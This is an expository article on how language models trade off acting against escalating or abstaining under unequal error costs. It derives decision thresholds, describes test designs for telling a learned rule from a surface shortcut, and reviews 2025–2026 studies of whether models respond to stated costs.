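# Do language models learn decision rules? Testing transfer across error costs, wording and domains

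## How should unequal error costs change a decision?

Language models now do a good deal of routine office work, such as sorting applications and flagging abusive comments. For each case, the model chooses an answer, then chooses whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard account of how to make the second choice, based on simple arithmetic. Experiments can test whether language models follow that account, and whether training can teach it to them in a way that carries over to new situations.

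*Act or Escalate?* by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), a study of when models hand work over to people, includes a loan applicant who wants $12,000 to consolidate debts. The applicant has been employed for five years and has a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3% and a credit score of 712. The model must predict whether the lender will approve the application, so a prediction is correct if it matches the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower would repay. If the model acts on a wrong prediction, someone bears the consequences. If it passes the case to a loan officer, the officer spends time on an application that the model may well have judged correctly.

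A model escalates when it hands a case to a human. The equivalent in question answering is to abstain, which means declining to answer. A model's decision policy maps a case and its stated costs to the action the model takes. The cost ratio, R, is the cost of acting on a wrong answer divided by the cost of escalating or abstaining. The decision threshold is the probability at which two actions have equal expected cost, so the best action changes there. Framing is the wording and payoff description of a decision problem whose best action stays the same. For example, "a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review" and "a wrong decision costs $40 and a review costs $10" are two framings of one problem. The domain is the subject matter of the cases, such as loans or hotel bookings.

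### Deriving the threshold

Let escalation cost 1, in whatever unit is convenient. Acting on a wrong prediction then costs R, and acting on a right one costs nothing. Write p for the probability that the model's prediction is right. A model that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of R(1 − p), while escalating costs 1 for certain. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

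R(1 − p) > 1.

Dividing both sides by R gives 1 − p > 1/R, which is the same as

p < 1 − 1/R.

The choice between acting and escalating depends only on the chance of error and how much an error costs relative to a review. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs four times as much as a review, so that R = 4 and the threshold is 0.75. With p = 0.70, acting has an expected cost of 4 × 0.30 = 1.20, which is more than the review's cost of 1, so the model should escalate. With p = 0.80, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.20 = 0.80, so the model should act. Over a hundred applications with p = 0.70, acting every time produces about 30 errors and a total cost of about 120, compared with 100 for sending them all to the loan officer. Over a hundred applications with p = 0.80, acting every time costs about 80.

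The derivation assumes that the goal is to minimise average cost, which suits a lender with many applications better than one who could not survive a single bad loss. It also assumes that the human is always right. If the loan officer made the same expensive mistake in 5% of cases, escalating would cost 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.20, and the threshold would drop from 0.75 to 0.70. In a yes-or-no task, the rule calls for escalation only when R exceeds 2, because a model that always picks the likelier of two answers has a p of at least 0.5, which is the threshold at R = 2.

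The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) treated machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem. He assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections (cases where the machine declines to name a character), and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. In 1970 he published a general account of how errors trade off against rejections. The same year, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated his rule for two classes: reject whenever the larger class probability is below a threshold t. This threshold is at least one half and depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. Machine learning researchers still call this the reject option, and escalation is the same option with the rejected case passed to a person.

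### One rule, several notations

Experimenters write error costs in different ways, which makes their results look less comparable than they are. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an exam-style scheme in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns zero. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average, so answering is at least as good as abstaining when p is at least λ/(1 + λ).

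This is the loan rule again, with R = 1 + λ. If we count costs from the best possible result, one point, then a correct answer costs nothing, abstaining costs the one point forgone, and a wrong answer costs 1 + λ. We can count this way because, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, multiplying every cost by the same positive number only changes the unit, and adding the same number to every cost only moves the baseline, so neither changes which action is best.

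A third option is to state the confidence threshold directly instead of the costs, as in an instruction to answer only when more than 75% confident. A threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t) and a cost ratio of 1/(1 − t).

| Cost ratio R | Penalty λ | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.98 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.99 |

So R = 4, λ = 3 and t = 0.75 are the same instruction. A penalty of 4 is easy to confuse with a cost ratio of 4, but it corresponds to a ratio of 5 and a threshold of 0.80. A model at p = 0.77 should therefore abstain under a penalty of 4 but act under a cost ratio of 4.

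In the table, doubling R from 2 to 4 raises the threshold by 25 percentage points, while doubling R from 50 to about 100 raises it by one point. A model that followed the rule perfectly would barely change its behaviour between the last two rows, unless many of its probabilities fell in that one-point gap. Researchers who varied only the high penalties could mistake such a model for one that ignores costs.

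Equivalent notations may not be equally easy for a model. A model given a threshold only has to compare two numbers, while one given a cost ratio has to either work out the threshold first or compare the expected costs.

### When the two errors differ

So far every wrong answer has cost the same, but this is rarely true for a lender. Approving a bad loan can lose the principal, while refusing a good one loses only the profit. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) study decisions with unequal error costs in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. The model either acts or holds back without knowing whether an event will happen. Acting when the event does not happen is a false positive and costs c_FP. Holding back when it does happen is a false negative and costs c_FN.

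The letter p now stands for the probability of the event, whereas before it stood for the probability that the model's own prediction is right. If the lender has a 30% chance of approving an application, p is now 0.30, but it would have been 0.70 under the earlier definition, because the model would predict a refusal and have a 70% chance of being right.

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the threshold

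p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

and the model should act when p is at or above it. One of the cases in Yamin and colleagues' test set concerns a student who may drop out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 0.091. If the chance of dropping out is 10%, offering support has an expected cost of 90 and holding back has one of 100. The right action is to offer support to a student who will, nine times out of ten, stay anyway.

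Elkan's central point about cost-sensitive decisions is that it can be best to act as if one thing is true when another is more probable, though this can look like a mistake. In his example, a bank must decide whether to approve a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 in annoyed customers. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but approve a $100 payment until the chance passes about 15%. Because the costs depend on the individual payment, one fixed threshold for all payments would be wrong for most of them.

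The escalation rule is a special case of the formula for two errors. If the model's prediction is wrong, the lender's best choice is to pay 1 for a review, so acting on the prediction costs only R − 1 more. If the prediction is right, escalating wastes 1. Putting R − 1 and 1 into the formula gives (R − 1)/R, or 1 − 1/R.

Yamin and colleagues also turn rewards into costs by measuring each action against the best one available in the same circumstances. This method identifies the best action but can misstate total gains and losses, as Elkan shows with a loan example. A well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 otherwise. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not he would have repaid. The cost of 1 is therefore a missed profit, measured from a different baseline than the cost of 5, and adding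 up these costs misstates what the bank gains or loses. The best decision is still the same whether the bank uses these costs or its actual gains and losses, since in both cases it should lend when the chance of repayment is at least five in six.

### When the probability is wrong

All of this assumes that p is correct. A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80%. An overconfident model's probabilities are too high, and an underconfident model's are too low.

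A model that applies the loan rule correctly at R = 4 can still make wrong decisions if it overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points. When its true chance is 0.70, it estimates 0.80, which is above the 0.75 threshold, so it acts when it should escalate. Its effective threshold is 0.65, and it wrongly acts on every case between 0.65 and 0.75. A model that understates its chance by the same amount has an effective threshold of 0.85 and needlessly escalates every case between 0.75 and 0.85 to the loan officer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, a constant bias of μ moves the effective threshold from τ to τ − μ, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

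The expected loss from a wrong action is R times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. At R = 4, where the threshold is 0.75, the loss is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 of a review if the true p is 0.70, but only 0.04 if it is 0.74. Mistakes near the threshold therefore cause small losses, but a bare count of wrong decisions gives them the same weight as larger ones.

In practice, errors in probability estimates are seldom a constant shift. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature of a case as independent of the others, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while still ranking cases in roughly the right order. He suggests trying different thresholds to find one that leads to the same decisions as applying the correct threshold to accurate probabilities. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's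 rule also no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and using separate thresholds for separate classes works better.

Besides being calibrated, a useful model must give lower probabilities to the cases it gets wrong. If a model is right on 78% of loan applications and reports 78% for every one, it is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which to escalate. At R = 4 it acts on every application, and at R = 5, where the threshold is 0.80, it escalates every application.

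A bad probability and a bad rule can produce identical behaviour. An overconfident model with the correct threshold of 0.75 can act and escalate on exactly the same applications as a calibrated model with a mistaken threshold of 0.65. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know the probability p that the model used, and can either supply it in the prompt or ask the model for it. The model's answer is called its elicited belief. Yamin and colleagues judge each action against the belief the model reports alongside it, so a poor estimate followed by the right calculation counts as a correct use of the rule. However, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their own work, the confidence a model states may not be the one that drives its choice.

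### Putting the rule into a model

Elkan advised separating prediction from decision by training the classifier on the data as given, then computing the best action from its probabilities and the costs. One can do the same with a language model by asking it for a probability and applying the threshold in code, which Wang and colleagues try as a repair. But the code needs the costs as numbers. When they appear in the text of an email or a contract, the model has to find and weigh them itself, which is a reason to train the rule into the model.

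Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Those answers may include a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. In direct fine-tuning, the target for the loan at p = 0.70 is just the word "escalate". In chain-of-thought fine-tuning, the target also includes the calculation that comes before the answer: a 30% chance of an error that costs four times as much as a review gives an expected cost of 1.20, which is more than the review's cost of 1. Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model generates its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

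## How can a test tell a learned rule from a surface pattern?

A trained model can make the right choice on almost every loan application without weighing the chance of an error against its cost. It may instead rely on a surface pattern, a cue that gives the right answer on familiar items without using the quantities that determine it. For example, if "escalate" is the target answer for most training prompts with a large cost ratio, a model can do well by escalating whenever the prompt contains a large number. More prompts of the same kind will not reveal this, because the pattern holds in those too, so an experimenter needs cases where the rule and the pattern lead to different actions.

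### Two shortcuts on a grid of twenty cases

Suppose a test gives the model five loan applications, each at cost ratios of 2, 4, 10 and 20. The model's predictions for the five applications have a 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.93 and 0.97 chance of being right. The cheaper action in each of the 20 cases is as follows.

| Cost ratio (threshold) | p = 0.60 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.80 | p = 0.93 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
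| R = 2 (0.50) | act | act | act | act | act |
| R = 4 (0.75) | escalate | escalate | act | act | act |
| R = 10 (0.90) | escalate | escalate | escalate | act | act |
| R = 20 (0.95) | escalate | escalate | escalate | escalate | act |

Suppose a model ignores the costs and acts whenever p is at least 0.75. This fixed-threshold policy is wrong at R = 2 for the applications at 0.60 and 0.70, at R = 10 for the one at 0.80, and at R = 20 for those at 0.80 and 0.93. It agrees with the rule in the other 15 cases.

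Suppose a model ignores p and escalates whenever R is at least 10. This ratio-only policy is wrong at R = 4 when p is 0.60 or 0.70, at R = 10 when p is 0.93 or 0.97, and at R = 20 when p is 0.97. It also agrees with the rule in 15 cases.

Each of these policies scores 75% while leaving out one of the two quantities altogether, and no such policy can score more than 15 out of 20. A policy that ignores R must take the same action in all four rows of a column, so it can at best take the more common action in each column, which is right 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4 times. A policy that ignores p can at best take the more common action in each row, which is right 5, 3, 3 and 4 times. A score on this grid therefore starts to show that a model uses both quantities only if it is above 15. Always acting scores 11, and always escalating scores 9.

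Smaller tests are worse at telling a learned rule from a surface pattern. The fixed-threshold policy scores 5 out of 5 on a test that uses only R = 4. The ratio-only policy scores 4 out of 4 on a test that uses only p = 0.80, even though that test varies the costs and the policy responds to them.

Pairs of cases distinguish a learned rule from a surface pattern better than single cases do. The two cases in each pair below differ by one grid step in a single quantity, and that difference changes the correct action.

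| Pair | Correct actions | Fixed-threshold policy | Ratio-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.60, R from 2 to 4 | act, escalate | escalates twice | acts twice |
| p = 0.70, R from 2 to 4 | act, escalate | escalates twice | acts twice |
| p = 0.80, R from 4 to 10 | act, escalate | acts twice | both right |
| p = 0.93, R from 10 to 20 | act, escalate | acts twice | escalates twice |
| R = 4, p from 0.70 to 0.80 | escalate, act | both right | acts twice |
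| R = 10, p from 0.80 to 0.93 | escalate, act | acts twice | escalates twice |
| R = 20, p from 0.93 to 0.97 | escalate, act | acts twice | escalates twice |

If a pair counts only when both decisions are right, each shortcut's score falls from 15 out of 20 to 1 out of 7. The fixed-threshold policy fails every pair that changes R, and the ratio-only policy fails every pair that changes p. If a test used only one type of pair, one of the shortcuts would pass at least some of its items.

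Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, combines such comparisons into a single score. The prompt shows a model its own earlier answer to a trivia question, a stated probability that the answer is correct, and a threshold above which the model should give it. When the stated probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. When it is 20%, 40% or 95%, the choice should be the same at both thresholds. The score is the drop in the model's tendency to answer from the lower threshold to the higher one in the cases where the choice should change, minus the drop in the cases where it should not.

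A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1. The fixed-threshold policy scores 0 because its behaviour never changes. The ratio-only policy also scores 0 because it becomes more cautious by the same amount in every case, and the subtraction cancels this out. The 12 open model versions that Moon tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.037. A model that switches gradually around the right point can also score low (0.22 in Moon's example), so a low score doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold. Moon therefore also estimates where each model switches and how sharply.

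### Earlier work on shortcuts

Researchers ran into the same problem with language and image models before they tested cost ratios. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. A model can often get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples support this assumption and only 261 contradict it, so training does little to correct it.

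McCoy and colleagues built a test set in which the assumption, or one of two narrower versions of it, is right half the time and wrong half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Four models that had scored well on the ordinary MNLI test were almost always right where the assumption works. Where it fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. An average over the whole set would have been near 50% and looked like guessing. Scores this far below chance suggest that a model is consistently applying the wrong rule, but they are visible only when the experimenter reports the two kinds of item separately.

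In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed that the people who create a test set should also edit its items by hand, in small ways that usually change the right answer. In one example, a photograph shows two dogs of the same breed facing each other, and changing "two" to "three" in the caption makes a true caption false. They did this for ten existing datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. They also counted how often a model gets every item in a set of edits right, which is the same idea as scoring the pairs above together.

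They say a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is in the wrong place but can't confirm that it is in the right place, because nobody can write out every possible edit. Moon likewise describes passing the threshold checks as necessary but not sufficient for compliance.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Three rules fit the training data, one based on shape, one on position and one on the number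 of white pixels, and no test with the same layout could tell them apart. The R = 4 row of the grid has the same weakness, since a fixed threshold and the full rule give identical answers there.

Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test of generalisation should differ clearly from the training data and have a well-defined intended solution. The second condition is hard to meet for images, where people may disagree about what a network should have learned. A cost rule meets it easily, because p and R determine the best action except at an exact tie. Geirhos and colleagues also want most current models to struggle with the test. That is sensible for choosing a benchmark, but a test that most models pass can still distinguish a rule from a shortcut.

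### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of test, both needed here. Its method, CheckList, borrows from software engineering, where testers who have no list of correct outputs often check how a program's outputs relate to each other. In an invariance test, the experimenter makes a change that should not affect the answer. In a directional expectation test, the change should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction.

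One system they tested was Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should make no difference, but it changed the tool's classification in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but it noticeably raised the tool's score in 34.6% of cases.

An invariance test can check whether a model applies an escalation rule regardless of framing. The decision on a loan application should stay the same whether the prompt gives the costs in dollars or as a ratio. Domain is slightly harder to test, because changing a loan application into a hotel booking also changes the case. The experimenter has to compare different cases with equal p and equal R, and expect the same action in both.

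Changing the cost ratio calls for a directional test, part of which works even when p is unknown. If a model follows the rule and its estimate of p stays the same, raising R can change its decision from "act" to "escalate" but never the reverse. Moon checks for violations by looking for questions that a model declines at one threshold and answers at a higher one. When the scoring rule was stated plainly, no fixed set of beliefs could justify a model's decisions on up to 40% of questions. Random sampling can't explain this, because Moon had the models always produce their most likely next word. But the check is weak, and both of the grid's shortcut policies pass it.

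Invariance tests are even weaker when used alone. A model that escalates everything gets a perfect score because it gives the same answer in every framing and domain. The fixed-threshold policy also gets a perfect score, as long as it can find p in the prompt. Both fail to respond to something that should matter, which Geirhos and colleagues call excessive invariance.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) distinguishes a learned rule from a surface pattern by dividing a prompt into the features that affect payoffs and everything else. Behaviour is portable if it varies only with the payoff features. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, the amount at stake is a payoff feature, but whether the proposer is called "Participant 365" or "Employee 47" is not. Unlike ordinary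 robustness to rewording, portability allows the model to change its answer when the payoffs change.

One experiment covers seven games from economics, each in 40 wordings. The researchers fit a regression that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs in some of the wordings, then use it to predict choices in another wording. They compare its predictions with those of a regression fitted directly to that other wording. If wording made no difference, the two would predict equally well. The average gap for four models was 0.349, on a scale where 0 means the two sets of predictions line up with the model's choices identically and 1 means they never overlap.

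Dong and colleagues prove that any model that always makes the evaluator's preferred choice is portable. But a model can be portable without always making that choice. One that always escalates, for example, is portable because its behaviour does not depend on the wording. A test of portability should therefore be paired with a test of whether the model changes its decision when the rule requires it.

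A test also needs to vary its factors independently. Moon varied the stated threshold and, separately, whether the prompt included a line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it. An experimenter who introduced the line and a high threshold together could easily have attributed the rise in abstention to the threshold.

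### Choosing the cases

Cases near the threshold are the most informative, because a model can score well overall without the information the rule requires. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model to read its probable accuracy from a sentence in the prompt and calculate the expected cost. When they deleted the sentence, the model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and used that instead. It still chose the right action about 84% of the time, because at ratios such as 2 or 50 almost any plausible accuracy leads to the same action. At R = 4, where the threshold is 0.75 and the exact accuracy matters, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

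Test cases should not be too close to the threshold. At an exact tie, neither action is a mistake. If the experimenter's estimate of p may be off by five percentage points, a case three points from the threshold has no reliable right answer either. Stating p in the prompt avoids this problem, but then the model doesn't have to estimate p. Because mistakes near the threshold add little expected cost, it makes sense to report the average cost as well as the share of correct decisions.

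Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking whether a very simple baseline already does suspiciously well. For a cost rule, this means calculating the scores of a model that always acts, a model that always escalates, and the best policies that ignore p or R. These scores depend on the mix of cases. If "act" is the correct answer for 80% of the items, a model that always acts scores 80%.

Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they changed only the penalty for a wrong answer. At penalties of 5 or less, the models' choices mostly agreed with the best policy given their stated confidence. At 10 and above, agreement on the harder question sets dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues found that the models were answering almost everything at every penalty, although the low-penalty results alone would have suggested that they were weighing the costs. On the grid, a model that always acts scores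 5 out of 5 at R = 2 and 1 out of 5 at R = 20.

A baseline can also set a minimum score for a useful model. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 of Moon's model versions earned fewer points than a model that abstained on every question would have. As Moon acknowledges, this does not show that they applied a bad rule. They were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer, so they may have lost points because they overestimated their accuracy.

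Most tests use cost ratios well above 1, so a large number in the prompt always favours escalating. With a ratio below 1, a large number can favour acting instead. If a review costs four times as much as a wrong decision, R is 0.25, and the model should act even on a prediction that is probably wrong. A model that simply multiplies the number in the prompt by the chance of error and compares the result with 1 will wrongly escalate at p = 0.70, because 4 × 0.30 = 1.20. The true expected cost of acting is 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.075 of a review.

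A test can also reverse the wording without changing the ratio. "A review costs a quarter as much as a wrong decision" still means R = 4, so at p = 0.70 the model should escalate. "A wrong decision costs a quarter as much as a review" looks similar but means R = 1/4, so the model should act without a review. To get both right, it has to work out which cost is which. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that an error costs more than a review, so their test includes no ratios below 1. Yamin and colleagues use some cost pairs in which a false positive costs ten times as much as a false negative, and others in which the reverse is true, so a large number is a reason to act as often as a reason to hold back.

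Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. Suppose a model escalates an application 80% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will then produce different decisions 32% of the time (2 × 0.80 × 0.20). If decisions also differ 32% of the time between two framings, the framing may have had no effect. The experimenter has to repeat identical prompts to learn how much disagreement to expect from chance.

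Yamin and colleagues ran each decision prompt twice and asked for each probability five times. Their software produced identical text whenever the prompt and random seed were the same, so they gave every repeat its own seed. With a shared seed, they would have measured the noise as zero and attributed all of it to something else.

Finally, a model's probability may shift when it is given the error costs. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right at 0.80 from the loan application alone. When R = 10 is added, its estimate rises to 0.95 and it acts. Acting is correct at 0.95 because the threshold is 0.90, but at the original 0.80 the model should have escalated. The estimate should have stayed at 0.80 because nothing about the applicant changed.

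Yamin and colleagues ask for the probability once from the evidence alone and again, in a fresh conversation, together with the decision. They score how much the stated belief shifts separately from whether the action matches the belief. According to Moon, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models chose better when the decision was posed alone or broken into answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected values. This also suggests that a single accuracy figure mixes several abilities.

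### What to keep out of training

For a model trained to follow the rule, the result also depends on how the test cases relate to the training cases. A held-out ratio, framing or domain is one that the experimenter uses only for testing. For example, if training covers the ratios 2, 4, 10 and 20, any other ratio in the test is held out.

New applications at those same ratios test only whether the model can handle unfamiliar applicants. A model that stored four thresholds, one for each ratio, would score 20 out of 20 on the grid and get all seven pairs right, even if it couldn't calculate a fifth threshold.

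A ratio of 6 tests interpolation between the training values. The correct threshold is about 0.83. A model that treats 6 as if it were 4 will wrongly act at p = 0.80, and one that treats 6 as if it were 10 will wrongly escalate at p = 0.87. The grid has no case between 0.80 and 0.93, so it would catch the first mistake and miss the second. A model might also interpolate linearly between the thresholds for 4 and 10, which gives 0.80 at R = 6. This would be close enough for most office work, whether or not it counts as a learned rule, because it differs from the rule only for cases between 0.80 and 0.83.

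A ratio of 50 tests extrapolation, meaning performance beyond the training values. Raising the ratio from 20 to 50 moves the threshold only from 0.95 to 0.98, so a model that treats every large ratio as 20 will still make the right choice at 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.93. Only the application at 0.97 reveals the error, because acting there has an expected cost of 50 × 0.03 = 1.50. An experimenter who tests R = 50 without any cases between the two thresholds could wrongly conclude that the model has extrapolated.

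Some framings and domains are closer to the training data than others, though they can't be ordered on a single scale. Doubling every dollar amount in a prompt, for example, barely changes the framing. Yamin and colleagues sort their eight framings into four classes of two. One class contains a bet and a financial trade, both of which offset the loss if an event occurs. In some training runs they hold out one framing but train on the other in its class, and in others they hold out the whole class. A model that succeeds only when it has trained on the other framing may have learned how bets and trades tend to go, rather than how to find the costs in an unfamiliar description.

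New combinations need their own test, and there are two kinds. If training includes loans with ratios of 2 and 10 and hotel bookings with ratios of 4 and 20, then a loan with a ratio of 4 is a new combination of familiar parts. When a held-out domain appears in a held-out framing, both parts are new. A model might handle a new domain or a new framing alone but fail when they occur together. Yamin and colleagues include such cases by testing each trained model on familiar and held-out framings in both familiar and held-out domains. However, their main charts give error rates by framing and by domain separately, so they can't show whether the combination is harder than either change alone.

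The tests of 2026 differ a good deal in which of these changes they cover.

| Test | What varies in the prompts | What stays out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 | No training |
| Dong and colleagues | Payoffs, and 40 wordings of each of seven games | No training of the language models |
| Moon | Stated threshold, crossed with the wording of the option to abstain | Some thresholds |
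| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Six cost ratios and several wordings of the costs | One of four domains |
| Yamin and colleagues | Five pairs of error costs and eight framings | Five of 20 domains, and two framings at a time |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju train and test on the same six cost ratios, and Yamin and colleagues do the same with five cost pairs. Both studies can show that a trained policy carries over to new subject matter, and the second can also show that it carries over to new descriptions of the payoffs. But a model that had memorized a threshold for each set of costs could handle those costs as well as one that had learned a general rule.

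## Do models as released change their decisions when the stated costs change?

Memorized thresholds are less of a concern with models as released, because their developers probably didn't train them on the exact cost ratios in a test. An experimenter can state the cost of an error in the prompt, raise it, and see whether the model abstains more often. In most such experiments from 2025 and 2026, abstention rates barely changed with the stated costs, although some large models became more cautious as the cost of errors rose.

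### Stating the scoring rule

The proposal to put a threshold in the prompt comes from research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to give confident false answers. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed that test instructions state a confidence target, the minimum chance of being right at which a model should answer. If the target isn't stated, a cautious model does best when wrong answers are penalized heavily, and a bold one does best when the penalty is light. Stating the target means the same model can do best at every penalty, by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the target.

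The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Under this rule, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above t.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At 50%, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so a model's score is the share of questions it gets right minus the share it gets wrong.

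| Model | Share right, no rule stated | Right minus wrong, no rule stated | Right minus wrong, 50% threshold stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four scores were higher with the rule stated. Without it, GPT-5 was right on 49% of the questions and scored 0.05, so it must have been wrong on about 44% and declined about 7%. With the rule stated, it scored 0.18, presumably because it declined more questions that it would have got wrong than questions it would have got right.

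At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four models scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question. Answering scores higher than abstaining on average only when the share of right answers is above the threshold, so all four models were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered at the first threshold and fewer than 90% at the second.

These scores may be low because the threshold had too little effect on the models' decisions, or because the models applied it correctly but overestimated their chance of being right. The case study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It was meant to show that a stated rule rewards developers for reducing hallucination. As an example, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This raised GPT-5's score at the 50% threshold from 0.18 to 0.30,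 so disagreement between its answers was evidence of error that it had not fully used when deciding whether to abstain.

The smaller GPT-5-mini changed its behaviour much more, though weighing costs had little to do with it. It declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt stated no rule. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. This shows that GPT-5-mini can follow an instruction to guess, but not that it can work out from a set of scores when guessing is the better choice.

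### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

In their RiskEval test, Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers dozens of fields at expert level; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which covers school maths. The confidence threshold for answering is about 9% at a penalty of 0.1 and 99% at a penalty of 100. A model that followed the rule would answer almost every question at the lowest penalty and only those it was nearly certain about at the highest.

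The abstention rate on HLE barely changed across the whole range of penalties. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer every question only if it is at least 99% sure of each answer, but these models reported much less confidence. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on HLE averaged 51%. At 50% confidence and a penalty of 10, answering loses 4.5 points on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10), while abstaining loses nothing.

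The researchers measure this mismatch with policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model follows the rule, given its stated confidence. A model that answers with a stated confidence of 70% is consistent at a penalty of 1, where the threshold is 50%, but inconsistent at a penalty of 10, where it is about 91%. The researchers also apply the rule in code to each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for six of the ten models they report for HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are scaled for the size of the penalty, and abstaining on every question scores 0.

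| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule applied in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
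| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

Applying the rule improved every model's score, and GPT-5-nano gained the most. But its new score of −0.004 is almost exactly what it would get by never answering, because most of its stated confidences are far below 91%, so the rule makes it abstain on nearly every question. None of the ten models reached a positive score with the rule applied. The gains therefore show how much the models lost by answering at high penalties, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the models' confidence can identify the questions worth answering.

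A model can score well on policy consistency and still lose a great deal, because a model that is wrongly certain of its answers is consistent when it gives them. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest policy consistency of the ten models and one of the worst scores after the repair.

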